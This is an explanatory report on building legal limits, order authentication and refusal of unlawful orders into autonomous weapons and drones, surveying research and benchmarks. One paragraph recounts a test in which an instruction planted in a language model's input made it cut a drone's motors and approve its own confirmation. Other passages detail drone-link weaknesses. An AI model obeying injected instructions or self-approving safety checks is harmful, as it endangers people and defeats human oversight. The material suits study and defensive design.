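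The search also starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if that fails, so it minimises harm for the chosen weapon but not across all the weapons on board. In the team's hypothetical data, a guided bomb has a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy but endangers non-combatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and endangers them within 20 feet.

The team described two simulations of an unmanned aircraft whose controller, for the test, tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

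These simulations show that the logic can stop or redirect an attack when it receives correct facts. Two scenarios are too few to establish an error rate, and the designers assumed that targets would be identified accurately, which they called a major assumption. Missing facts are a particular problem. If the map had left out the cemetery, the software would presumably have produced no statement about a landmark, and the prohibition would not have applied.

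It is unclear what became of the work inside the Pentagon. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in such projects, although the Pentagon was still talking to him.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

A much newer proposal also puts the rules in a separate layer outside the AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which attaches legal documents to AI systems and checks each relevant action against them. Most of the work concerns companies and government departments, but part of it covers defence.

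The armed force first registers the system, the state of its AI model, the accountable officer and the scope of that officer's delegation. If an unauthorised update later changes the model, the mismatch with the registered state can trigger withdrawal of the system's authority.

A planner then writes the mission plan in the usual operation order format and adds "programmable clauses" to its paragraphs. Each clause states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. A drafting tool can suggest clauses from a library, but people decide which to adopt. A legal officer reviews the ROE and the plan, and the architecture records the officer who approves the plan as the person who set its scope.

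Before launch, a control server sends the device its "edge clauses", the ones that must work without a radio link. A dedicated chip tests every proposed action against them. In the paper's fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone with four edge clauses flies through mountains where it is expected to lose contact, and the chip blocks any manoeuvre outside them.

A check can allow an action, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to the control server. Escalating and forwarding need a working link. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to specify how a checker behaves when it cannot reach the server.

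When the link returns, the drone receives any order withdrawing its authority and sends its records to the server, which checks them against two further "cloud clauses". This check can reveal a breach but cannot undo it, so any clause meant to prevent an unlawful strike has to run on the device.

*Paired drafting* is the most useful idea for handling open-ended legal terms. The drafter keeps the original sentence and adds a narrower test, which need not be equivalent to it. For example, a plan might say "avoid excessive harm to civilians" and also ban firing when the sensors detect more than two people within 300 metres. The software enforces the ban, but the original sentence normally prevails in a later dispute.

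Paired drafting keeps the original sentence alongside the narrower test, so "more than two" is not treated as the definition of "excessive". A shot can still pass the test and be unlawful, and the authors accept that the clauses don't limit anything the drafter left out. As a partial remedy, the plan can name a human reviewer or an AI model to compare the action with the original sentence. A machine-learning component may block or escalate an action, but it may never override a denial.

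Much of this remains a proposal. Simulations are under way on a supercomputer to compare the harm AI agents cause with and without the architecture, but no quantitative results have been published yet. A provisional patent application covers the chip-based enforcement, and a separate paper on weapons is still to come.

The closest tested system to software-enforced rules of engagement is a rule layer that researchers at Flinders University placed around four AI models giving public-sector advice. Blycha and colleagues report that it improved every model across about 12,600 scored responses. Its designers excluded agents that take actions themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how a rule layer would work in weapons.

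### A worked rule set

Suppose planners want a loitering munition to attack air-defence radars and set six limits. The munition may fire only if all six tests pass:

fire permitted = area AND time AND target class AND identification AND distance AND civilian harm

Each test can return pass, fail or unknown. If any value is missing, the munition holds. If every value is present but at least one test fails, it rejects the target. The numbers below are invented.

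| Test | Limit | Radar A | Radar B | Radar C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Inside a box of 10 km by 8 km | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Time | 02:00 to 03:30 | 02:40 | 02:55 | 03:10 |
| Target class | One of two listed radar types | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Identification confidence | At least 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Distance from nearest protected site, minus 40 m for position error | At least 500 m | 820 − 40 = 780 m | 530 − 40 = 490 m | 900 − 40 = 860 m |
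| Expected civilian deaths | At most 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | No estimate |
| Result | | Fire permitted | Reject | Hold |

Radar B would have passed if the programmer had ignored the position error. Radar C is a more dangerous case because, if the software stored the missing civilian estimate as zero, the radar would pass every test even though nobody had looked for civilians. If the software has a separate value for "unknown", the munition holds fire, and if nobody resolves the doubt by 03:30, the time limit rules out the attack.

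Even Radar A's clean result could be wrong. Confidence scores are imperfect, and even with perfect calibration, one in 20 objects scoring exactly 0.95 would be misidentified. A wrong hospital coordinate would also make the distance test unreliable, even if the code worked correctly.

The harm estimate can be the same for very different risks. If four people each face a 1% risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. A 0.1% chance of killing 40 people in a shelter also gives 40 × 0.001 = 0.04. A commander might accept the first risk and refuse the second, but the test gives both the same result. Planners could rule out the shelter strike by adding a seventh limit, such as no more than five people within the lethal radius.

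### Which rules convert well

Limits on area and time translate well into software because instruments can measure them and the drafter has already specified the numbers. Lists also translate well, provided someone keeps them up to date. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a system in which language models commanded drones through a server, and code outside the models' control enforced a geographic boundary. In 62 trials, a model issued a command that would have taken a drone across the boundary, and the code refused every such command.

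Governments have had a similar experience turning legislation into code. New South Wales translated a regulation on community gaming in 2020, and Denmark has required new laws to be "digital-ready" since 2018. Blycha and colleagues report that most such work is still at the pilot stage and focuses on prescriptive rules, such as tax and benefits rules.

Methods for enforcing written rules in software also exist outside the military. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) turns social, legal and ethical rules into an abstract state machine, a precise model of a system's possible states and how it may move between them. Separate software uses the model to constrain the system while it runs. This approach can enforce any rule that someone has formalised, so the main difficulty is formalising the rules.

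Kevin Schieman argues in *LAWS and the Law* that it is hard to build machines that follow the laws of war because rules come in different kinds, words shift in meaning, and following a rule can require reasoning about the whole situation.

Hostile intent has all of these problems. A programmer could define it at a checkpoint as driving above 40 km/h after ignoring two warnings. A parent rushing an injured child to hospital might meet that definition, while a bomber who drives slowly and obeys the warnings would not. Raising the speed threshold would wrongly flag fewer civilians but miss more attackers.

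Rules about surrender are difficult to enforce because the software must first recognise that someone is surrendering. Arkin's algorithm included a branch that reclassified a surrendered or wounded enemy as a non-combatant and directed friendly forces to take the person prisoner, but neither of the two published simulations used that branch. Software might detect raised hands or a white cloth, but a soldier lying still could be surrendering, unconscious or taking aim. Holding fire at every possible sign of surrender would be safer for people trying to surrender, but it could make the weapon useless against infantry.

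Proportionality is hard to turn into a software limit because it weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Checklists can help somewhat. For *WARBENCH*, a test of language models on military decisions, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three experts in military law break legal principles into checklists of specific items. Across 27 scenarios, AI judges' verdicts matched those of human experts 88.9% of the time with the checklists and 71.1% without them.

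That is a substantial improvement, but the remaining errors matter. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two most accurate judges, got 25 of the 27 cases right and never marked a lawful decision as unlawful, so both of its errors must have been violations it missed. The judges also assessed written plans, whereas a weapon would have to establish the facts itself.

### When rules conflict

The simplest way to settle a conflict between rules is to let any denial override any permission, as many computer access systems do. Arkin's governor worked much like this. It checked prohibitions before obligations, so an order to attack convoys could never override the ban on attacking hospitals.

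Self-defence makes the simple approach harder to use. Suppose a mission rule forbids all fire within 500 metres of a hospital, and an enemy missile battery 400 metres from the hospital fires on the unit. Under the American rules, self-defence should override the mission rule, but the law still protects the hospital.

One workable order of priority would put legal prohibitions first, self-defence second and mission restrictions third. The software would then need a reliable test for self-defence, which again requires judging hostile intent. When time allows, the system can hold fire until the doubt is resolved. But if a ship's gun holds fire while a missile approaches, the ship may be lost, so the gun's designers have to settle the priorities before deployment.

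Exceptions cause a subtler conflict. A hospital can lose its legal protection if the enemy uses it to commit harmful acts, but only under strict conditions, including a warning. Programmers have been able to write exceptions in code since at least 1986, when researchers expressed the British Nationality Act as a logic program. But it is often better to leave exceptions that permit force out of a weapon's software. This makes the software stricter than the law, which ROE are allowed to be.

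In a coalition, the safest way to combine two countries' rules is to let a shared system take only the actions that both countries permit. Sometimes there may be none, for instance if one country requires visual identification and the other forbids flying below the cloud. Planners can find such conflicts before launch by running the combined rules on sample situations.

### Changing the rules during a mission

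Vestner considers flexibility an advantage of ROE because they usually define who may change each parameter at each level of command. Software has to preserve those differences in authority. Arkin's design required "two-key" permission to change constraints from the law of war, but it stored mission rules separately so that they could vary between operations.

Since subordinates may tighten rules but not loosen them, each level's permitted actions must fall within those of the level above. If S₀ is the set of actions a superior permits, S₁ the set the next commander permits, and S₂ the set the operator permits, then S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀. Software can reject an update that breaks this rule unless the update comes from someone entitled to widen the set. Blycha and colleagues build a similar "permission ceiling" into their architecture, but they have not yet formally proved that it holds at every step.

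Limits are harder to enforce when a weapon is out of contact, because it cannot receive changes to the rules. Suppose a munition last heard from headquarters at 02:15. At 02:30 the commander raises the minimum distance from protected sites to 1,000 metres. At 02:40 the munition finds Radar A, whose adjusted distance from a protected site is 780 metres, which passes the old rule but fails the new one. If the rules expired 20 minutes after the last contact, the munition would have stopped attacking at 02:35.

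Updates should also replace the whole rule set at once. A munition that received a new search area but kept the old list of protected sites might search a town whose hospitals are not on that list.

### Language models that read the rules

Developers can give a language model the text of the rules and have it assess each situation, instead of converting every rule into code. This approach is appealing for open-ended terms because a model can use context that a fixed test leaves out.

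*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of software that enforces rules of engagement at a simulated military checkpoint with drones and ground robots. The software retrieves the three rules most relevant to a command and gives them to a small language model, along with data such as the robots' positions and battery levels. A second check compares the model's decision with the rules. Gemma-2B, the most reliable of the four models tested, had a 100% success rate and responded in 4.17 seconds.

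The retrieval step could still miss the relevant rule. It relies partly on Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across the two. The command "attack truck east gate" shares two of six words with "keep drone east gate", a score of 0.33, but none with "never fire near hospitals", a score of zero. By that measure, an irrelevant rule about the gate would rank above the hospital rule. The second check uses the same model with a different prompt, so it may repeat the first one's mistakes.

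Many models can recite the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin et al., 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, ROE and military ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Models did worse when they had to weigh competing values, resolve ambiguity or apply proportionality under uncertainty. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions, but some of the refused questions were lawful ones about when a unit could engage.

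A high score on such questions does not demonstrate judgement. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians in return for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions, and a model can give it without assessing whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

Li and colleagues set a harder task, asking nine models to draft plans of action for 136 anonymised scenarios from conflicts since 1945. Legal compliance ranged from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. One weakness is that the three AI judges that scored the plans were also among the nine models tested, although the experts' checklists limited their discretion.

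With 60% of the sentences removed from each scenario, Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.52. Models often relied on whatever figures remained, such as troop numbers, instead of requesting clarification. A fixed rule to hold whenever any value is missing would have stopped them.

Results for a large model also don't carry over to the small one that a weapon might use. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to save memory, its compliance dropped from 31.0% to 7.5%. Explicit reasoning before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the five models that supported it.

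Older models did badly in simulated crises. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Newer models would probably do better on all these tests, but a force would still have to test the exact version it planned to field.

A civilian trial suggests that language models have some of the same trouble as fixed code. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a chatbot that helped people reflect mostly followed instructions that could be checked by counting. It kept 72% of its replies within a two-sentence limit in one study and used scripted endings in 98% of sessions. It was also told to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged people only 1.2% of the time. If military models behave similarly, they will be most reliable on rules that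 ordinary code already handles better.

It therefore makes sense to keep the countable limits in fixed code and allow a language model only to add a hold. Johns and colleagues likewise recommend a separate compliance checker that flags uncertainty and refers it to a person. A false alarm from the model then causes a delay or a missed shot, and the fixed limits still apply when the model overlooks a violation. The benefit would disappear if operators came to treat the absence of a warning as clearance to fire.

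## Verifying that an order is genuine

Limits in a weapon's software offer little protection if an enemy can change them by radio. A weapon therefore has to check who sent each order, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether it is fresh or a replay of an earlier order, and whether the sender has authority for this particular act. Soldiers do some of this informally, by recognising a voice or calling back, but a machine needs an explicit test for each.

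*Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a Portuguese prototype for unmanned vehicles that tests all four.

| Question | What goes wrong without a check | Check in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | An enemy forges an order. | A certificate ties each ground station and vehicle to its own key. |
| Did anyone alter it? | An enemy changes the target in a real order. | Each message carries a code calculated from its contents and a secret key. |
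| Is it fresh? | An enemy records a real order and sends it again later. | Vehicles discard duplicates and messages outside a 400-millisecond window. |
| Does the sender hold authority? | A real officer exceeds his or her powers. | A credential signed by the tactical commander lists the permitted operations and an expiry time. |

Military radios lack only the fourth check. They already encrypt their traffic, but if an enemy captures a ground station, the radio will still carry the station's commands. Tests of the prototype measured delays, with a tablet computer in place of the vehicle. Rebolo and colleagues analysed the prototype's resistance to attack only informally.

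### Codes and signatures

A *message authentication code* is a short string of bits that travels with a message and reveals unauthorised changes. According to NIST's *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2024), a draft from the American standards agency, the same secret key produces and verifies the code. The sender runs the key and the message through a mathematical function and attaches the result. The weapon stores the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. If someone has changed "hold" to "fire", the results won't match.

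An attacker without the key can still guess the code. A code of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, which all look equally likely to the attacker, so each guess has a one in 2ⁿ chance of being right. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the documentation for a widely used drone protocol, specifies a 48-bit code, so a guess succeeds about once in 281 trillion attempts. At 1,000 guesses a second, a success would take about 8,900 years on average, compared with about a minute for a 16-bit code.

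These odds assume that the checking software works. Mondoo's *CVE 2026 6331*, a record of a software flaw, describes a routine that could accept an empty code as valid, which would let an attacker pass the check without guessing a code.

A badly designed code can also protect against forgery but not alteration. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives an example in which a commander sends a three-digit number. Even numbers mean "attack Russia", odd numbers mean "attack China", and every genuine number leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. An enemy who guesses blindly has a one in 337 chance of producing a valid order. But an enemy who sees the genuine order 12 can add 337 to get 349, which also leaves a remainder of 12 and changes the target from Russia to China.

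Shared keys are a weakness in a chain of command because anyone who can check a code can also make one. If an enemy extracts the key from a captured drone, they can forge orders that every other drone with that key will accept. A *digital signature* avoids this by using two keys. The commander signs with a private key, and the weapons check the signature with a public key that cannot create new ones. Signatures are longer than authentication codes and slower to compute, which is probably why the Portuguese prototype uses them for certificates and credentials but protects individual messages with authentication codes. MAVLink's 48-bit code is called a signature, but both ends share the key, so an enemy could extract it from a captured drone.

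### Old orders and late orders

A replayed order is identical to a genuine one except for its timing. The simplest defence is a sequence number that must always rise, so that after order 46 the weapon accepts only 47 or higher. MAVLink uses timestamps in the same way. A receiver discards a signed message if its timestamp is older than that of the previous message on that link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock.

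Both methods depend on memory. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposed defence for robots that language models control, includes a proof that a completed order can never pass its checks again, provided the robot keeps a correct record of completed orders. If a crash wipes the record, a random one-time number in the order no longer prevents reuse. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the documentation for a common autopilot, describes an everyday version of this problem. The autopilot saves its latest timestamp when it shuts down properly, but most operators disconnect the battery instead. On restart, the timestamp typically returns to the day the key was installed, so an old recorded command might look new.

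An order can also arrive late without being replayed. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a bridge at 14:00, jamming delays the message until 16:00, and by then refugees are crossing. The order has a new sequence number and a valid code, so only an expiry time would stop it. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), a simulation of air and ground drones, reports that a supervisor's authorisation guaranteed that events happened in the right sequence but not that they happened in time. The supervisor was a script, so the experiment did not include human delay.

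Designers have to set an order's expiry time to allow for radio delay. Rebolo and colleagues measured round trips of 839 to 968 milliseconds on tactical radios, which implies one-way delays of about 420 to 484 milliseconds, longer than the prototype's 400-millisecond window. They report minimal message loss, so the prototype presumably compensated for the delay somehow. A drone that used the same window without compensating could reject genuine orders from its commander.

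### A genuine order from the wrong officer

Suppose Major Reyes commands a drone unit. The task force commander has signed a credential that lets her order strikes on air-defence radars and missile launchers within a set area until 18:00. The commander has kept engagement authority over bridges, because friendly troops may need them. At 14:05 Reyes orders drone 12 to destroy a bridge. Her credential is like those in the Portuguese prototype, except that it also specifies classes of target.

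| Check | What drone 12 finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The certificate belongs to Reyes's station, and nobody has revoked it. | Pass |
| Alteration | The recalculated code matches. | Pass |
| Freshness | The order is number 47, the last was 46, and it expires at 14:20. | Pass |
| Recipient | The order names drone 12. | Pass |
| Area and time | The bridge is inside the area, and the credential runs until 18:00. | Pass |
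| Target class | The credential lists radars and missile launchers. The order says "bridge". | Fail |

The drone holds and reports the reason to Reyes and the task force commander. With only a bare "order invalid", Reyes might suspect jamming and resend the order. If the commander wants the bridge destroyed, he can sign the order himself or issue Reyes a wider credential, and the drone will run the same checks on either.

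The check compares the credential only with the order's contents. If Reyes had labelled the bridge a missile launcher, the order would have passed, and catching the mistake would have required another safeguard. Rebolo and colleagues also assume that the commander's terminal is physically secure. An enemy who controlled it could issue credentials that every vehicle would accept.

A commander sometimes has to revoke authority early, for instance when an enemy captures a ground station. In the prototype, the commander broadcasts a signed list of cancelled credentials. Vehicles accept it only if it is newer than the list they hold, then pass it on and close the affected links. Cancelling one station's control and connecting another took about 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi and 1.2 to 1.8 seconds when part of the route used tactical radio. An enemy who jams the broadcast can keep a cancelled credential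 working, but only until it expires. Blycha and colleagues describe the same limit in their own architecture.

### Requiring more than one person

Under a two-person rule, no one can carry out a dangerous act alone. In American missile launch centres, two officers must each enter and turn a key. The general form is *k-of-n approval*, in which any k people out of a group of n must agree. A weapon can enforce this by requiring k valid signatures, or by *secret sharing*, which splits an unlock code so that no single holder knows it.

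A straight line can illustrate secret sharing. Suppose the unlock code is 7, the height at which the line y = 3x + 7 crosses the vertical axis. Three officers each receive one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can combine their points to draw the line and read off the 7. One officer alone learns nothing useful, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different arithmetic, but the principle is the same.

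The choice of k and n trades security against availability. If each officer is reachable 80% of the time, independently of the others, a rule that requires two particular officers can be met 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. A two-of-five rule can be met 1 − 0.2⁵ − 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 99.3% of the time, but an enemy can then forge an approval by stealing any two of the five keys instead of a specific pair.

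Extra approvals help much less when people rely on each other to catch errors. If each of five people misses an error one time in ten, and they check independently, an error should get past all five once in 100,000 times. In 2007, however, an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six live nuclear warheads that everyone took for dummies. *Nuclear Command and Control* says that the storage crew worked from an outdated schedule, the ground crew didn't look through the missiles' inspection windows, the control centre didn't check the numbers the driver called in, and the navigator didn't check the wing carrying the live warheads.

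Software can reproduce this failure. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, the server that passed a language model's commands to a drone required confirmation before cutting the motors, but it sent the confirmation request and its one-time code back to the same model. When the researchers planted an instruction in the model's input, the model sent the command to cut the motors, returned the code, and stopped them in simulated flight. A second approval adds protection only if it comes from a person or system that the first party cannot control.

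### What drones can borrow from nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s President Kennedy ordered technical controls on the roughly 7,000 American nuclear weapons then with NATO commands. His science adviser worried most about unauthorised use by American officers, though the government told Congress that the aim was to protect the weapons from foreigners. The resulting *permissive action link* is a lock, built deep into the weapon, that prevents arming until someone enters the right code.

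The lock is part of a wider American rule that a warhead may detonate only if the President or a lawful successor has authorised it, the officer in charge of the unit has given a clear command, and the physical environment matches real use, such as the acceleration of an artillery shell. A control system has to check both the authority to order a weapon's use and the ability to unlock it. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, distinguishes authentication codes, which prove that the person giving the order is legally entitled to give it, from enabling codes, which unlock the weapon.

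Much of this would work for drones. A munition could stay locked in storage and transit, and arm only after a valid release order, a sensed launch and a command from the local operator. Each drone should also have its own key. Nuclear engineers rejected using the same code in every weapon because it might leak during maintenance, and the risk is greater for drones because an army is far more likely to lose a drone than a warhead. For the most sensitive targets, Blycha and colleagues propose requiring separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer before force is used, each through an independently administered system.

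The nuclear model is too slow and too centralised for most other purposes. All American nuclear authority traces back to one person, while rules of engagement spread conventional authority across many commanders. A ship's gun has only seconds to respond to a missile, so two officers could hardly approve each shot, though they could approve switching the gun to automatic. Nuclear weapons also have guards, inspections and mechanisms that wreck a stolen warhead, whereas a cheap drone might only be able to erase its cryptographic keys.

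Permissive action links also provide most of their protection before the release order. Another article in War on the Rocks observes that American safeguards concentrate on preventing use before the President authorises it, and argues that no command system can reconcile wartime flexibility with tight control. An autonomous weapon system goes on selecting targets after release, so its limits have to keep working after it is unlocked.

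### Updates as standing orders

A software update can change how a weapon handles every later order, so it should undergo at least the same checks as an order to fire. The weapon should confirm who signed the update, that the file is intact, that it is newer than the installed version, and that the signer has authority over that part of the system. Without the version check, an enemy could reinstall a genuine but obsolete version with a known fault, or an old no-strike list that lacks a new field hospital.

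Different signers should control different parts. The officer who sets tonight's search area does not need the power to replace the target-recognition model, and the contractor who trained the model should not be able to change the ROE. Requiring two signatures would be sensible for changes to rules derived from the law of war, as in Arkin's "two-key" design. A model that keeps learning in the field is a harder problem because it changes without anyone signing the change. Comparing it with its registered state, as in Blycha and colleagues' design, could reveal such changes.

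Attackers can also exploit physical access. PX4 accepts a new signing key only through a USB cable, so a remote attacker cannot replace the key. But the key is stored on a memory card, and anyone who can reach the card can copy the key or disable signing by removing the card. The U.S. Senate's HALO Act would require anti-tamper mechanisms, as well as continuous monitoring to identify changes that call for new testing or legal review.

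A valid signature shows that an authorised person approved the file, but not that the model in it works properly. If someone tampered with the training data before approval, the damaged model would still carry a valid signature.

### Failures in the field

Public evidence about attacks on military drone links is thin, and much of it comes from governments with a stake in what is reported. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, reports Lithuania's account of how Moscow steers Ukrainian drones onto allied territory, which is one government's accusation against an adversary. The article categorizes this as "spoofing", which often means sending false navigation signals. If that is what happened, the drones may have had genuine orders but miscalculated their location, and checking the orders would not have helped.

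Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, but the cause of the drone's loss is still disputed. Iran said it had brought the aircraft down electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

The weaknesses in ordinary drone software are better documented. Rebolo and colleagues criticise MAVLink for lacking authentication. Its second version offers message signing, but the PX4 autopilot leaves it off by default. Switching it on has no effect until someone installs a key, and until then the autopilot accepts every message. Armed forces that buy commercial drones in a hurry could easily miss this.

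### Firing and stopping

Any check that blocks false orders can also block genuine ones. Jamming may damage the authentication code on a recall order or delay the order until it expires, and a weapon that requires full authentication will then continue an attack its commander has cancelled. Designers can't treat such failures as rare. Losey (2023), in *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, quotes Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who takes it as given that "in places, our communications are going to break and fail".

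The level of proof an order needs depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Let p be the probability that an order is genuine, H the harm from ignoring a genuine order, and L the harm from obeying a false one. Obeying is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p is greater than L / (H + L). Suppose a wrongful strike is 19 times as harmful as a missed one. For an order to fire, L = 19 and H = 1, so the weapon should obey only if p is above 95%. For an order to stop, L = 1 and H = 19, so the threshold falls to 5%.

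*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* applies the same idea to unarmed aircraft. The server requires no confirmation code for an emergency stop that lands the drone or brings it home. When its data on the aircraft are out of date, it rejects commands that start motion but still allows those that recover the drone. Cutting the motors in mid-air does require confirmation, because the aircraft would fall on whatever is below. During testing, the researchers found and fixed one emergency-stop mode that lacked this step.

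In war, the 5% figure can't justify obeying every unsigned stop order. An enemy who learned that drones obey them would transmit them constantly, and almost every stop order the drones received would then be false. Designers have to reach the lower threshold by relaxing some of the checks. A weapon could still require a valid code but accept a stop order from any officer in the chain of command, without a second signature, and obey it even if it arrived late. The weapon could also hold for a few minutes and ask for confirmation when the evidence is weaker, such as a damaged message that appears to be a recall. Repeated false alarms would still delay the force, so designers would need to limit how often an unconfirmed message can trigger a hold.

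An order to stop should require stronger proof when the weapon is protecting people, because a false one could shut down a ship's gun and leave the ship defenceless against an incoming missile. For attacking weapons, the time limit set before launch remains the fallback if a recall order doesn't get through.

### Genuine but unlawful

An order can pass all of these checks and still be a crime. If the task force commander signs an order to bomb a hospital full of patients, the certificate, code, sequence number and credential may all be valid. Checks on authority can enforce a ban already written into the credential, but they cannot establish whether the attack is lawful.

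Nuclear command also separates the question of whether an order is genuine from the question of whether to obey it. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains that American nuclear orders must trace their authority to the President and that nobody else holds a formal veto, and it treats defiance of an order as a separate issue. The codes establish only that the order came from someone entitled to give it. The people who receive it still decide whether to obey, a decision that a drone does not make if it checks only signatures.

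## Refusing unlawful orders

Soldiers must refuse an order to bomb a hospital full of patients, even when the order is genuine. Armed forces rely on that refusal as a last safeguard, although they also punish most disobedience and train soldiers to obey. A weapon that checks only who sent an order lacks this safeguard, so some lawyers want such weapons built to refuse unlawful orders.

### What the law asks of people

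Military law starts from a duty to obey orders. Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, a brief that draws on Australian law, states that soldiers may presume an order is lawful if it falls within the superior's professional competence and nothing about it is clearly illegal. If an order is ambiguous, they must ask for clarification, and if they get none, they must act within the law of armed conflict.

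The presumption does not cover a *manifestly unlawful order*, whose illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary understanding. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) treats the duty to disobey such an order as customary law, which binds every state. These are mainly orders to commit war crimes or crimes against humanity. The category is narrow because soldiers, few of whom are lawyers, can't make a full legal assessment of every order.

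Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order excuses a soldier's crime only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful under the article, which in practice leaves the defence mainly for war crimes.

Article 33 does not protect a soldier who refuses an unlawful order. States negotiating Additional Protocol I considered a rule against punishing anyone for refusing to commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, but the proposal fell short of a two-thirds majority.

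The court-martial of Lieutenant William Calley applied this test. In March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Calley testified that his captain had ordered him to kill everyone there, which the captain denied. The judge told the jury that such an order would not excuse him if he knew it was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The jury convicted him of murder.

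On appeal, William Calley's lawyers argued for a more lenient test that would protect soldiers of the lowest intelligence. The Court of Military Appeals replied in 1973 that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam must have known that he could not kill unresisting villagers, some of them infants. Because the crime was obvious without legal training, the court did not have to decide how well an ordinary soldier should know the finer points of the law.

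Countries differ on when soldiers should refuse an order. Grimal and Pollard find that American and British guidance mostly tells soldiers to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones. The test in Canadian guidance is whether an order "shocks the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person". German soldiers should not carry out an order that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose.

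American and German courts treated refusals to support the Iraq War differently. In 2006 First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy because he believed the war was illegal. His argument failed because American military courts do not apply the duty to disobey to the decision to wage war, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A German major refused to work on a NATO software project that might have supported the same war, and in 2005 a German federal court acquitted him on grounds of freedom of conscience. The programmers of a machine that refuses orders would have to choose between these standards, and a coalition's machines could respond differently to the same order.

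### The case for a machine that refuses

A soldier who suspects that an order is criminal still has many reasons to obey it. Grimal and Pollard list the threat of court-martial, loyalty to the group, patriotism, damage to their career and the fear of looking like a coward. A machine has no career to protect or comrades to be loyal to, and it could check an order against a complete database of the law in the time a soldier takes to read the order.

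Their proposal would put each order through four stages:

1. The system checks that the order is authentic.
2. It asks whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions. It repeats these checks as the situation changes.
3. It compares the order with other treaties, military manuals and the ROE, and looks for an improper motive, such as revenge.
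4. It carries out the order or refuses it.

The paper suggests that such a system might have prevented the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The software might have picked up the airliner's identification signal and blocked the missile. This is a good argument for a second check. But the captain mistakenly believed an enemy aircraft was attacking his ship, and a clear warning might have been enough to correct him.

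In another of their scenarios, which is closer to a criminal order, a command centre tells an armed robot to get information from enemy soldiers "by any means necessary". Grimal and Pollard say the robot should ask what this means, and in any case must not use torture. They would apply the same limit even if national doctrine had redefined torture, as the American government tried to do under President George W. Bush. In their view, doctrine may help interpret a treaty but cannot weaken it.

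Grimal and Pollard's proposal would require far more of a machine than the law requires of a soldier. They want the system to behave like a military lawyer and to reject even lawful orders that conflict with policy or come from a vengeful officer. They do not explain how software would detect a vengeful motive. The second stage of their proposal also requires a proportionality judgement, which Arkin left to people in his design for an ethical governor.

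They compare their system with the anti-stall software in an aircraft, which corrects a pilot's error. Their own footnote shows the risk in that comparison, because a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019. A system that can only stop attacks is less dangerous than one that can push an aircraft's nose down, but it can still get people killed if it refuses an order to defend them.

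### Refusing, holding, warning and referring

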